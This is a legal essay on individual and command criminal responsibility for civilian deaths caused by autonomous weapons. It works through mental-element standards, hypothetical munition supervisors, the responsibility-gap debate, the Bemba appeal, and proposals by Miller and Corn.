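The state is responsible in any case. SIPRI (2022) describes state responsibility as a complement to individual criminal responsibility, since it covers any act or omission that breaches the state's international obligations. Gaeta argues that an attack by a state's armed forces is the state's own act whatever weapon they use, even if it hits something nobody intended to hit. She rejects Boutin's view that the link between human conduct and an autonomous weapon's strike can be too weak to make the state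 responsible. Victims could therefore have a claim to compensation even if every soldier involved is innocent. A prosecutor can't use state responsibility to punish the officer who gave one person ten munitions to watch, and would have to examine the officer's own conduct instead.

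## What the supervisor must have known or intended

The supervisor at the depot had a duty to abort the strike and had 17 seconds to do it. To convict that supervisor of a war crime, a court must also find a guilty state of mind, and negligence is usually not enough. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) explains that negligence does not satisfy the mental element for unlawful attacks under either Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute. Some states do punish certain war crimes committed negligently, while others treat the same conduct as a disciplinary matter.

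Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces the high threshold to the moral idea that people are not personally to blame for what they did not in some way intend. The threshold also has a practical basis, because soldiers acting in good faith make lethal mistakes in every war. A Just Security article on an American attack on an Afghan hospital warned that victims will not find a standard credible if it covers too little, and soldiers will not accept it as legitimate if it covers too much.

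### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

| State of mind | What the person foresees | Attitude to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | That the harm may happen | Wants it |
| Indirect intent | That the harm is practically certain | May regret it |
| Dolus eventualis | A real risk of harm | Accepts it or doesn't care |
| Recklessness | A real risk of harm | Takes the risk without justification, perhaps hoping for the best |
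| Negligence | No risk, though a careful person would have seen one | None |

A supervisor can know a fact, such as who is on the bus, or know that a result will follow, such as the passengers' deaths. Many legal systems treat someone who knows that a result is practically certain as intending it.

The difference between recklessness and negligence is whether the person was aware of the risk. A reckless supervisor realises that the munition may kill civilians and lets it continue without a good reason. A negligent supervisor doesn't realise this, but a reasonably careful person in the same position would have. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so a supervisor who knowingly takes a 10% risk of killing a busload of people to destroy some tents is reckless, while one who never notices a 90% risk is negligent.

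Lawyers have long argued about how dolus eventualis, a concept from continental European law, differs from recklessness. On one view, a reckless person would rather the harm didn't happen, whereas a person with dolus eventualis accepts that it may happen. The case of a supervisor who hopes no harm will occur can depend on this fine distinction.

### What "wilfully" covers

Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I applies to unlawful attacks committed "wilfully". The ICRC's 1987 commentary takes this to include someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but not someone guilty of ordinary negligence. The commentary calls this attitude recklessness, although its description is closer to dolus eventualis.

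The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the commentary's reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully, and later judgments repeated this. Saxon reports that, for crimes a person commits directly, the tribunals generally required that the person at least be aware of a substantial likelihood that the crime would result.

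*Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) disputes that this is settled law, arguing that the case for recklessness relies mainly on the decisions of international tribunals, while states remain primarily responsible for trying wartime offences. The objection is fair for supervisors, who are much more likely to face a court martial at home than a trial in The Hague. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) takes the other side, finding significant evidence that some strikes that armed forces call mistakes are crimes, because recklessness can be enough.

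### How the International Criminal Court reads Article 30

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Being aware that it might occur isn't enough. According to Saxon, the International Criminal Court excluded both recklessness and dolus eventualis in its 2012 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Justice in Conflict reports that the court kept to this strict reading in the case of another militia leader, Germain Katanga.

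This is still open to argument because the Statute defines unlawful attacks with a separate word, "intentionally". Bo and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether this word sets the same standard as Article 30 and whether it could include dolus eventualis. The word could also make the test stricter. In a 2008 ruling in the Katanga case, the court treated the crime of attacking civilians as requiring direct intent, meaning that the attacker must have been aiming at civilians.

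Neither treaty contains a separate war crime of indiscriminate attack, meaning firing without aiming at any particular military target. Bo points out that in its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, the court treated such attacks as the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor could use that judgment against a supervisor who let a weapon fire at whatever it found, but would still have to prove more than risk-taking.

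### Five supervisors at the depot

Suppose the munition diving on the depot of tents and tyres also has software that should break off the dive if it recognises a civilian vehicle near the target, but the software mistakes the bus at the gate for an army lorry. In every version below, thirty passengers die and an abort command would have saved them. The table assumes that the court accepts that failing to stop an attack can count as launching one.

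| The supervisor | If recklessness is enough ("wilfully") | Under Article 30, as the ICC reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the bus, realises the software has missed it, and does nothing | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspects there is a bus and avoids looking | Probably guilty | Doubtful |
| Sees the bus, knows the software misses one bus in five, and hopes for the best | Probably guilty, but disputed | Probably not guilty |
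| Sees the bus and is sure the munition will turn away | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Is asleep | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A supervisor who realises that the software has missed the bus is guilty even without wanting anyone to die, because the deaths are practically certain. But the munition is aimed at the depot, so the natural charge is launching a disproportionate attack. Both treaties define that crime as an attack launched "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive harm, so the supervisor must know about the tents as well as the bus. A supervisor whose commander had said that the depot held missiles might honestly think the strike was still proportionate. At the ICC, the Elements of Crimes also require the accused to have made that value judgement, which helps a defendant who never considered proportionality.

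The phrase "in the knowledge" also makes it harder to rely on recklessness under Additional Protocol I. A strict court could acquit both the supervisor who avoids looking and the one who sees the risk but hopes no civilians will be harmed, even though "wilfully" alone would cover both. The Galić judgment was less strict, requiring only that the attacker know of circumstances that gave rise to an expectation of excessive casualties. The hopeful supervisor knows of such circumstances, because a one-in-five chance of thirty deaths means six expected deaths, which is far too many for some tents and tyres. If the munition had instead selected the bus as its target, the charge would be attacking civilians, which has no "in the knowledge" requirement.

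Lawyers would disagree most about a supervisor who knew the weapon's failure rate and did nothing, but hoped that no one would be killed. In a common-law court, that hope is no answer to a charge of recklessness. But German courts distinguish people who accept a result from people who seriously trust that it won't happen, and treat the second group as only negligent. The supervisor would argue that they never accepted the deaths. The prosecutor would reply that someone who knows the failure rate and does nothing has no reason to trust that nobody will die.

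At the ICC, a one-in-five chance falls well short of a result that "will occur". If failures are independent, though, the chance that the software misses at least one bus rises to 89% after ten buses and about 99% after twenty. A supervisor who always leaves buses to the software can be almost certain that it will eventually kill a busload of people, but never that it will do so in a particular attack. Because each charge concerns a particular attack, this supervisor could remain outside Article 30 indefinitely. Hathaway and Khan reasonably ask whether "mistakes" that recur predictably, and that nobody studies or corrects, are really mistakes, but Article 30 gives a prosecutor little help with that question.

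The supervisor was asleep when the bus arrived and so was unaware of any risk. A prosecutor could look instead at the supervisor's earlier decision to carry on while drowsy. That decision may have been reckless if buses stopped at the gate every few minutes, since the supervisor would then have known that civilians were likely to be in danger. If the district was normally deserted, the supervisor would have foreseen only a vague possibility of missing something. Either way, the supervisor would not have known that a busload of people would die, so Article 30 would not be satisfied.

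A supervisor who watches closely is therefore more exposed to a war crimes conviction than one who sleeps on duty. The law is right not to treat a tired supervisor as a mass murderer, but a system that left neglect unpunished would be a poor one, which is one reason for having separate offences of neglect.

### Choosing not to know

A supervisor may notice something large pull up at the edge of the picture and turn to another screen to avoid finding out what it is. If recklessness is enough to convict, the case is easy, because recklessness requires only awareness of the risk. The case is harder if the prosecutor must prove knowledge.

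Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American criminal codes, people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. According to Saxon, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal could similarly presume that a superior knew of subordinates' crimes if the superior had the means to find out about them and deliberately chose not to. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon is in charge of a machine, not of people, so a court would have to extend the tribunal's rule by analogy.

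Article 30 contains no such rule. It defines knowledge as "awareness that a circumstance exists", and the ICC must interpret definitions of crimes strictly. Judges could still treat turning away as evidence of knowledge, because a supervisor who looks away to avoid seeing a bus must already have a fairly good idea that one is there. The inference is weaker if the shape could just as well have been a lorry or a shadow, and a supervisor who thought so would probably be acquitted.

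Deliberate ignorance is different from ignorance caused by a bad display. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an AI system's inferences may be unreliable in ways that its interface doesn't show. The briefing covers decision-support systems and expressly excludes autonomous weapons, but a supervisor's screen can have the same fault. If the screen presents the label "army lorry" as certain and hides how often such labels are wrong, the supervisor may never become aware of the risk. Human Rights Watch presents this as a reason why users cannot comply with the law, but it is also a reason why courts may have to acquit them.

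### Honest mistakes

A supervisor who is wrongly sure that the munition will turn away has made a mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute, this is a defence if the mistake means that the supervisor lacked the required mental element. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, though judges are less likely to believe that a supervisor really made an absurd one.

The Galić judgment was stricter about mistakes over who the victims were. It allowed a conviction if the attacker "should have been aware" that they were civilians. That is the language of negligence, which is hard to reconcile with the judgment's own exclusion of negligence. In doubtful cases, the prosecutor had to show that no reasonable person could have believed that the target was a combatant. This rule would not cover the trusting supervisor at the depot, who knew that the passengers were civilians and was wrong only about what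 the machine would do.

How much a supervisor must know about the machine is less clear. Saxon argues that a commander who reasonably chooses and programs a weapon has no criminal intent if it still hits civilians, but also that ignorance of a system's capabilities is no excuse. Both principles are difficult to apply to a supervisor who trusts the software because they never read the manual. Bo and colleagues suggest a sensible starting point. Users may assume that a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith, and the weapon's legal review can inform a manual that lists the conditions for lawful use. Using the weapon outside those conditions can then be evidence of what the user knew or intended. If the manual includes a warning that the software can't recognise buses after dark, a supervisor who has read it will struggle to claim that they honestly trusted the software at night.

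Past attacks carried out by people suggest that prosecutors rarely test these distinctions. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. A general told the Senate that the hospital "was mistakenly struck". Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) reports that the United States disciplined 16 people administratively, and it describes the killings as reckless or negligent but not intentional. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the absence of criminal charges "inexplicable" and said there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness as a war crime. The case of the hopeful supervisor depends on the same question of whether recklessness is enough, but the Kunduz dispute never reached a criminal court.

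### Whether a warning turns inattention into recklessness

If the trusting supervisor had attended training on automation bias a month earlier, the prosecutor might argue that the supervisor had learned about the danger of trusting machines too much, ignored it, and was therefore reckless.

The defence has the better argument. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk at the time, and the supervisor had learned a fact about people in general. Most drivers know that tired people cause accidents, but it doesn't follow that a driver who fails to notice a cyclist has knowingly risked killing one. Automation bias also removes doubt, so the people it affects most are the least likely to think of the warning. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an article by Bo, similarly concludes that even if the law accepted dolus eventualis,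 that standard would often not be met when people work with autonomous systems, because these systems change the conditions in which people perceive and think. Bo and colleagues add that automation bias, complicated interfaces and opaque design can make even negligence hard to prove.

A specific warning is different. If the instructor had said that this munition misses one bus in five, and the supervisor remembered it on seeing the bus, the trusting supervisor would be in the same position as the hopeful one. A supervisor who was told about the buses but forgot is negligent, perhaps seriously so. Even without a warning, a trusting supervisor could become a hopeful one by realising during the watch that they had stopped checking the screen properly and then carrying on. The prosecutor would still have to show that they were aware of the danger to civilians, and not only of the lapse.

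Courts should be wary of giving a general warning more weight. If they did, an army could protect itself by having every recruit sign a form about automation bias and then assigning each one to watch ten munitions.

### The dispute over a responsibility gap

At the depot, a strike that the supervisor could have stopped can kill thirty people without anyone having the state of mind that a war crime requires. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) includes cases in which a person carries out the forbidden conduct while relying on an algorithm.

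Human Rights Watch (2015) gave the best-known version of this argument. It warned that fully autonomous weapons could commit unlawful acts "for which no one could be held criminally responsible". Even a commander who knew of a possible unlawful act might be unable to prevent it if communications had failed or the weapon was too fast. Human Rights Watch thought negligence could support a civil claim if the harm was foreseeable, but did not think this would replace criminal punishment. It has since put the issue in terms of victims' rights, saying in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that these weapons would contravene the right to a remedy, along with other human rights.

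The most prominent critic of this view is Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes. *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier, whereas real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. Nobody is guilty of a crime when a normally reliable missile malfunctions, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle that they genuinely believe to be a tank. In Heller's view, a responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and better target recognition should make it smaller.

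Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that there is an accountability gap but not that it is inevitable. Bo doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are few statistics on human targeting errors and no agreement on how many machine errors are tolerable. People and machines also cause errors together. Engineers label the data, the software influences the soldier, and one error leads to another. Each person involved can then blame someone else's part of the process.

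In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that the comparison is difficult but unavoidable, and that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. He considers it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. He also argues that automation bias is a problem only if the machine is inaccurate, and that if it is accurate, the greater danger is that people will overrule it.

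Part of this disagreement comes from two ways of measuring the gap. The numbers here are invented:

| | Unlawful-looking strikes on civilians | Someone had a guilty mind | Nobody did | Share in which nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Autonomous weapons | 50 | 1 | 49 | 98% |

Heller could say the gap has shrunk because fewer civilians die in strikes for which nobody is guilty, while Human Rights Watch could say it has grown because a victim's family now has almost no chance of seeing anyone convicted. Heller's measure seems right for deciding whether to use a weapon. It is less useful for judging whether criminal law still gives anybody a reason to be careful, and without such a reason the number of strikes might rise above fifty.

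Heller's point about accuracy also shows that the gap is likely to be widest when the software is reliable enough for supervisors to trust it but still kills a busload of people every few months. Supervisors soon learn not to trust software that misses one bus in five, so those who do nothing are reckless. If it misses only one in a million, trusting it is reasonable, and the rare deaths resemble those caused by a faulty missile.

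No court has yet had to decide what a supervisor must have known or intended. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. Bo expects that as soldiers increasingly become supervisors, prosecutors will bring more charges for omissions, and the law will move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk-taking. For that to happen at the ICC, the judges would have to abandon their reading of Article 30, or states would have to amend the article. Bo also warns that courts may simply blame operators, the risk that Elish described.

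*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a 2026 essay in the Oxford Political Review, argues that responsibility remains with the political and military leaders who decide to use these weapons. It compares the weapons to landmines. It says that after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission ordered compensation for mine deaths and injuries, and did not treat the lack of human oversight as breaking the chain of responsibility. The comparison supports holding states responsible, but it doesn't establish that any individual is guilty. A general who approved the munition months earlier knew nothing about this bus. Commanders can be convicted on the lower standard that they should have known, but only of crimes their subordinates commit, and the supervisors who trusted the machine or fell asleep have not committed one.

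## The criminal liability of commanders

The lower standard for commanders comes from a doctrine called command responsibility. It lets a court convict a commander of crimes that subordinates committed, if the commander failed to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors need the doctrine when a commander gave no unlawful order but did too little. A commander who deliberately sends a munition to kill civilians is already guilty as an attacker.

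### What a prosecutor must prove

The doctrine of command responsibility appears in Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Article 87 of the Protocol sets out the underlying duties. Commanders must prevent breaches, suppress and report them where necessary, and make sure that their forces know the rules.

| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute, military commanders | Rome Statute, civilian superiors |
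|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Superior and subordinate | Forces under the commander's effective control | Subordinates under effective control, in activities within the superior's responsibility |
| State of mind | Knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen | Knew, or should have known | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
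| Failure | Did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them to the authorities | Same as for military commanders |
| Link to the crime | None stated | The crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control | Same as for military commanders |

The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* says that customary law contains a similar rule, which also applies in civil wars. It stresses that commanders aren't automatically liable for whatever their troops do, since the law requires them to take only the steps within their power.

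Courts examine the element of effective control most closely. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) explains that the judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba defined it as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the authorities. Signs of it include the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or replace people, and to send forces into battle and withdraw them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) notes that formal authority creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut. In the valley, an officer who can change the watch roster, discipline a supervisor and suspend all the munitions has effective control of the crew, whereas an adviser whose opinion the crew respects does not.

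Judges disagree about what link is required between the commander's failure and the crime. Bemba's trial judges said it was enough that the crimes would not have happened without the failure, though they did not rule out a weaker test. Other judges in the case accepted a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, and two appeal judges thought no causal link was necessary.

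### Why "should have known" comes close to negligence

A supervisor who never noticed the bus at the depot is not guilty of a war crime, however careless, but a military commander may be guilty of subordinates' crimes without having noticed them. This is the closest international criminal law comes to punishing negligence.

Courts differ on when commanders are liable for crimes they did not know about. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that the commander already have some information pointing to the crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard seems to demand more. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case interpreted it as a duty to find out, and described a commander who fails to do so as negligent. The trial judgment did not settle the point.

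Suppose the supervisors under a commander have spent a month deliberately letting munitions hit civilian vehicles. If the commander left a local hospital's letters of complaint unopened, he or she would probably be liable under either test. If no complaint arrived because the commander never set up a way to receive reports, the older test points to acquittal, but the ICC could convict.

Even at the ICC, a negligent commander is liable under command responsibility only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The subordinate must usually have acted with intent or knowledge.

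Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, traces the rule to the US Supreme Court's 1946 decision on the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, and argues that it gives commanders a powerful incentive to stay informed about their troops and respond to signs of misconduct. But it can lead to verdicts that seem too harsh, because a commander who was merely careless may be convicted of murder. The Yugoslavia tribunal softened the rule in one case by holding the commander responsible for neglecting a duty, in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes. According to Spadaro, most scholars and judges still hold that commanders are responsible for the crimes themselves.

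### Treating the weapon as the subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias, law professors at Sheffield, would apply the doctrine of command responsibility to a commander whose subordinate is a machine. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks, but their reasoning would apply equally to a loitering munition.

One argument compares an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier. Soldiers make their own decisions, but within a system in which a commander plans, directs, monitors and corrects what they do. An autonomous weapon operates within the same system, and most of the usual signs of effective control apply to it. A commander can give it instructions, change them, watch what it does and withdraw it. If the weapon hits the wrong target, it has not disobeyed, because it carried out the order but processed the information differently. Control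 would be missing only if the weapon pursued its own goal outside the commander's framework, and might be doubtful if it acted too fast for anyone to follow.

The harder step is to show that a machine can commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether a program could have knowledge, in the sense of detecting a circumstance and calculating a result, but they prefer to argue that "crimes committed" in Article 28 requires only the wrongful act, such as an attack on civilians, not a guilty mind. They point out that courts convict commanders without identifying the soldiers who committed the crimes. A commander must also step in before a crime is complete, and remains liable if the soldier who killed civilians escapes conviction because of a mental impairment. These points fit their view that command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect.

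If command responsibility applied to autonomous weapons, a commander who failed to install an update that helped the weapon recognise civilian networks, or who ignored reports of a defect, "should have known" what would happen. Commanders could not plead ignorance of the technology or accept the machine's output without scrutiny. Their duty to repress crimes would require them to correct or withdraw the weapon.

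Spadaro, who teaches international law at Utrecht, rejects nearly every step of the argument for treating an autonomous weapon as a commander's subordinate. Spadaro argues that commanders also aim, limit, replace and withdraw ordinary weapons, which nobody considers subordinates, and that control over a tool differs in kind from authority over a person. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them when training fails. A machine has neither quality, and nobody can punish or deter it. Effective control also includes the power to discipline subordinates or send them to court, which a commander could never do with a machine.

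Most importantly, a machine has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be liable. Spadaro accepts that commanders may remain liable when a soldier has an excuse, but excuses are exceptional and concern people who could ordinarily be guilty, which a machine never could be.

Spadaro has the better reading of existing law. Courts can convict a commander without identifying the soldiers who shot a group of prisoners, because the way the prisoners died shows that somebody meant to kill them. A munition's strike on a bus doesn't show that anyone meant to kill the passengers. Buchan and Tsagourias's definition is also too broad. If the wrongful act is enough, a missile that hits a bus because of a jammed fin has met the requirements for a crime. The only remaining question would be whether its guidance system is sophisticated enough to make it a subordinate, and it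 would be odd for a commander's guilt to depend on that.

States could change the law, for example by amending the Rome Statute. Spadaro doubts that they should, because whoever was nominally in control would then be liable for accidents even when none of their subordinates was guilty. Most of what Buchan and Tsagourias want from commanders is sensible, but it would be better used to set out commanders' duties than to define murder.

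### Treating the supervisor as the subordinate

A human supervisor fits the ordinary meaning of "subordinate", because the commander gives the supervisor orders and can punish disobedience. But for the commander to be liable as a superior, the supervisor must have committed a crime. Of the supervisors at the depot, the one who trusted the munition and the one who fell asleep committed none, and the one who hoped for the best probably committed none that the ICC would recognise. The clearest case of a crime is the supervisor who realised that the software had failed to detect the bus and did nothing.

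Even then, the prosecutor has to connect the commander to the crime. A commander who assigned an exhausted soldier to supervise ten munitions should have known that the soldier would miss things, but that doesn't mean the commander should have known that the soldier would recognise a bus full of civilians and let a munition hit it. Earlier incidents, or talk in the control room about civilians deserving to be hit, would be much better evidence of that than the soldier's exhaustion and workload.

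Perversely, a commander who organises the watch badly is less exposed to this liability than one who organises it well. Poor organisation makes it more likely that any deaths will result from fatigue, confusion or misplaced trust and that the supervisor will be innocent, which leaves the commander with no subordinate's crime to answer for. A well-rested supervisor with a clear display and few munitions to watch has fewer excuses, so the commander is more likely to have a crime to answer for.

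A supervisor can also be innocent because the commander concealed a weapon's fault. Suppose the commander learns that a munition often mistakes buses for lorries but doesn't tell the crew, and the next supervisor trusts the munition and a bus burns. A prosecutor could still try to show that the commander committed the crime through the supervisor, which the Rome Statute allows even if the supervisor is not guilty. But the prosecutor would then have to prove that the commander had intent and knowledge, as with any other attacker. Proving that the commander should have known would not be enough.

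Spadaro thinks that a weapon's first malfunction may not be a crime by anyone, but that it puts both the operator and the commander on notice. If the commander lets people continue to use the faulty weapon, the commander may be liable for the crimes they then commit with it. Spadaro adds that those people must have the required state of mind. A supervisor who knows that 3% of strikes go wrong may be reckless but lacks the intent that the ICC requires, so in that court the warning might not make either the supervisor or the commander guilty.

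Command responsibility is easiest to apply to what a commander does after a crime. Suppose a recording shows a supervisor at the depot saying "that's a bus" and then not intervening. A commander who watches the recording, reports a software fault and sends the supervisor back to the console has failed to refer a crime to the authorities. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the commander could have foreseen the crime.

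### What commanders have to do

Commanders remain bound by their duties even when nobody can prosecute them for a breach. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* points out that a commander can violate IHL by conduct that is not a war crime under the ICC's definitions. Decisions on command responsibility also describe in some detail what a conscientious commander does, and much of this applies to autonomous weapons.

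In these decisions, "necessary" measures are those that suit the purpose, and "reasonable" ones are those within the commander's actual power. One such measure is conducting operations in a way that reduces the risk of crimes. For a commander with an autonomous weapon, that would include assigning enough supervisors to keep watches short and limiting how many munitions each one oversees. A commander who can't get enough supervisors can still launch fewer munitions.

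Training has to cover the machine as well as the law. Spadaro says that operators need to know how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it, and that the commander must understand it well enough to judge whether people are using it lawfully. She regards this as implicit in the duty of constant care. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to ensure that the weapon has been properly tested, and not to deploy it where they can neither control it nor predict its behaviour. They add that nobody expects a commander to check every line of code or predict everything the weapon might do.

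Reports matter because a weapon's errors are easy to dismiss one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests found one wrong target in every 1,000 strikes. At that rate, a force that carries out 100 strikes has about a 10% chance of at least one error, a 0.5% chance of two or more, and a 0.015% chance of three or more. One error could well be bad luck, but after three, the commander should conclude that the test figure doesn't hold where the weapon is being used. If the errors happen in three different units, though, each unit's commander may know of only one, so someone more senior has to collect and compare the reports.

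Commanders must stop using a weapon known to misfire. Spadaro quotes the view that a superior may have to order "the standing down of the system" until engineers have reprogrammed or adjusted it. A local commander may be unable to correct the software but can almost always refuse to launch the munition, which is a reasonable measure by any standard.

### Bemba and the distant commander

A commander may be thousands of kilometres from the weapon and the crew. Bemba's case is the leading one on what the law requires of distant commanders, and the judges disagreed.

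Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), whose troops fought in the neighbouring Central African Republic from October 2002 to March 2003. The trial judges convicted him as a commander in 2016 for murder, rape and pillaging by those troops, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, according to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018).

Bemba had taken some measures. The appeal judgment of the ICC (2018) lists those that the trial judges considered, including inquiries, a court martial, a speech to the troops, and letters to a United Nations representative and a human rights organisation. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate. One inquiry didn't pursue reports of rape and led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for pillaging minor items and small sums. Another looked only at pillaging and apparently didn't interview any soldiers. The trial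 judges also found that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They said he could have trained and supervised the troops properly, given clearer orders and changed where they were deployed.

In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. The majority first excluded many of the individual acts because they fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It then held that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes the majority as saying that a court cannot fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to leave it free to do its work. Buchan and Tsagourias read the judgment as requiring a court to consider whether the shortcomings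 were serious, whether the commander knew of them, and whether he had the power and the practical means to correct them.

The majority also thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a "remote commander" faces with troops in a foreign country. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018). Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* objected that a commander's motives can be relevant to whether his measures were reasonable. Its companion article, *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility*, argued that the trial judges had in fact considered the distance, and warned that a general distinction based on location would help distant commanders avoid their duties.

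The acquittal protects a commander who responds sensibly to a strike that goes wrong. If a commander asks independent engineers to find out why a munition hit a bus, and they miss the fault, the commander has not necessarily failed. The protection is weaker if the engineers state on the first page of their report that they had no access to the munition's records and the commander does nothing about it.

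The legal test is what a particular commander could do, and distance is a poor measure of that. Distance should count for less with an autonomous weapon than it did for Bemba, who had difficulty investigating soldiers and questioning witnesses in another country. A commander on another continent may have the munition's video, its records and a working command to suspend it, and can use all of them remotely. Finding out who was on the bus may still require people on the ground.

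### Miller's test of adequate control

Governments have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" over a weapon means. *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes to define it as the control that a responsible commander needs. The law requires commanders to prevent and deal with violations, but it has never required them to fire every weapon themselves.

Miller derives three requirements from this. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and explain it to their forces, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. Further controls depend on the circumstances. Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly more likely than a person to mistake something else for a tank. On a road far from any town, the commander could restrict it to hours with little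 traffic and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to mark areas where the weapon can't fire. In the town itself, the weapon might need human supervision, and if jamming then cut the link to its supervisor, it would have to stop attacking.

The proposal makes the amount of supervision depend on what could go wrong, and it uses powers that armies already understand. The requirement to investigate is a good addition. Miller says that if nobody can work out why the weapon hit the wrong target, commanders will probably have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

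Miller is less convincing on criminal liability. He accepts that a commander is not liable for an unforeseeable first failure, which he compares to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray. But he says that a commander who then fails to investigate, or who had not applied proper controls beforehand, could be criminally liable. If only the machine failed, Spadaro's objection applies, because no subordinate has committed a crime. Investigating failures and applying proper controls are good command practice, but the doctrine of command responsibility may not make a commander criminally liable for neglecting them.

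He also says that a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time. That is true of one particular failure, but a complex weapon can fail in many ways. It may mistake a bus for a lorry and later a combine harvester for a tank, and the first error may have given little warning of the second. Updates can also introduce new errors. A commander can set the time and area in which a weapon operates without having any real influence on what it does there, which is the starting point of Corn's argument.

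### Moving responsibility to the people who approve the weapon

Corn compares the weapon to a soldier. Basic training only begins to form a soldier's judgement, and the unit's commander continues the work through further training, example and discipline. An autonomous weapon's judgement is already formed when the commander receives it. The commander is like an officer who is sent a recruit straight from basic training in the middle of a battle, except that the recruit would learn from the officer and the weapon does not. The commander therefore has to take the weapon's compliance with the law largely on faith.

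Corn concludes that responsibility should follow influence, and proposes "procurement responsibility" for the military or civilian officials who approve and field an autonomous weapon. If the weapon later causes a violation, and the review process was objectively insufficient to ensure compliance with the law, the official who approved the weapon would be criminally responsible. Corn wants the duty to fall on the person who decides, rather than on the technicians and lawyers who advise. He expects officials who know this to demand better evidence. He would also require more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because engineers can examine software more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person.

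The idea is attractive because these officials have far more time to decide than any supervisor at a console. It is also practical in a country like the United States, whose directive already requires named senior officials to approve many of these weapons, so a prosecutor would at least be able to identify who approved them.

Corn's proposal to extend command responsibility to procurement officials has serious problems. Corn concedes that these officials rarely command anyone and that the present doctrine can't support the change. Buchan and Tsagourias, who stretch the doctrine further than most, expressly exclude people who authorise weapons for military use, because those people have no effective control over the weapon during an attack and no link to the particular crime. Command responsibility also requires an underlying crime, which Corn's proposal doesn't supply. The official would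 be answering for a machine's error, perhaps years after signing the approval and perhaps in a war that had not begun at the time.

Corn may also underestimate the role of field commanders. In Miller's example, the same weapon is acceptable on an empty road and dangerous in a town, and the commander on the spot chooses where to use it. An official who approved it for use against tanks in open country should not answer for a commander who sends it into a market. If the law moved all responsibility to the official, the commander would have less reason to be careful.

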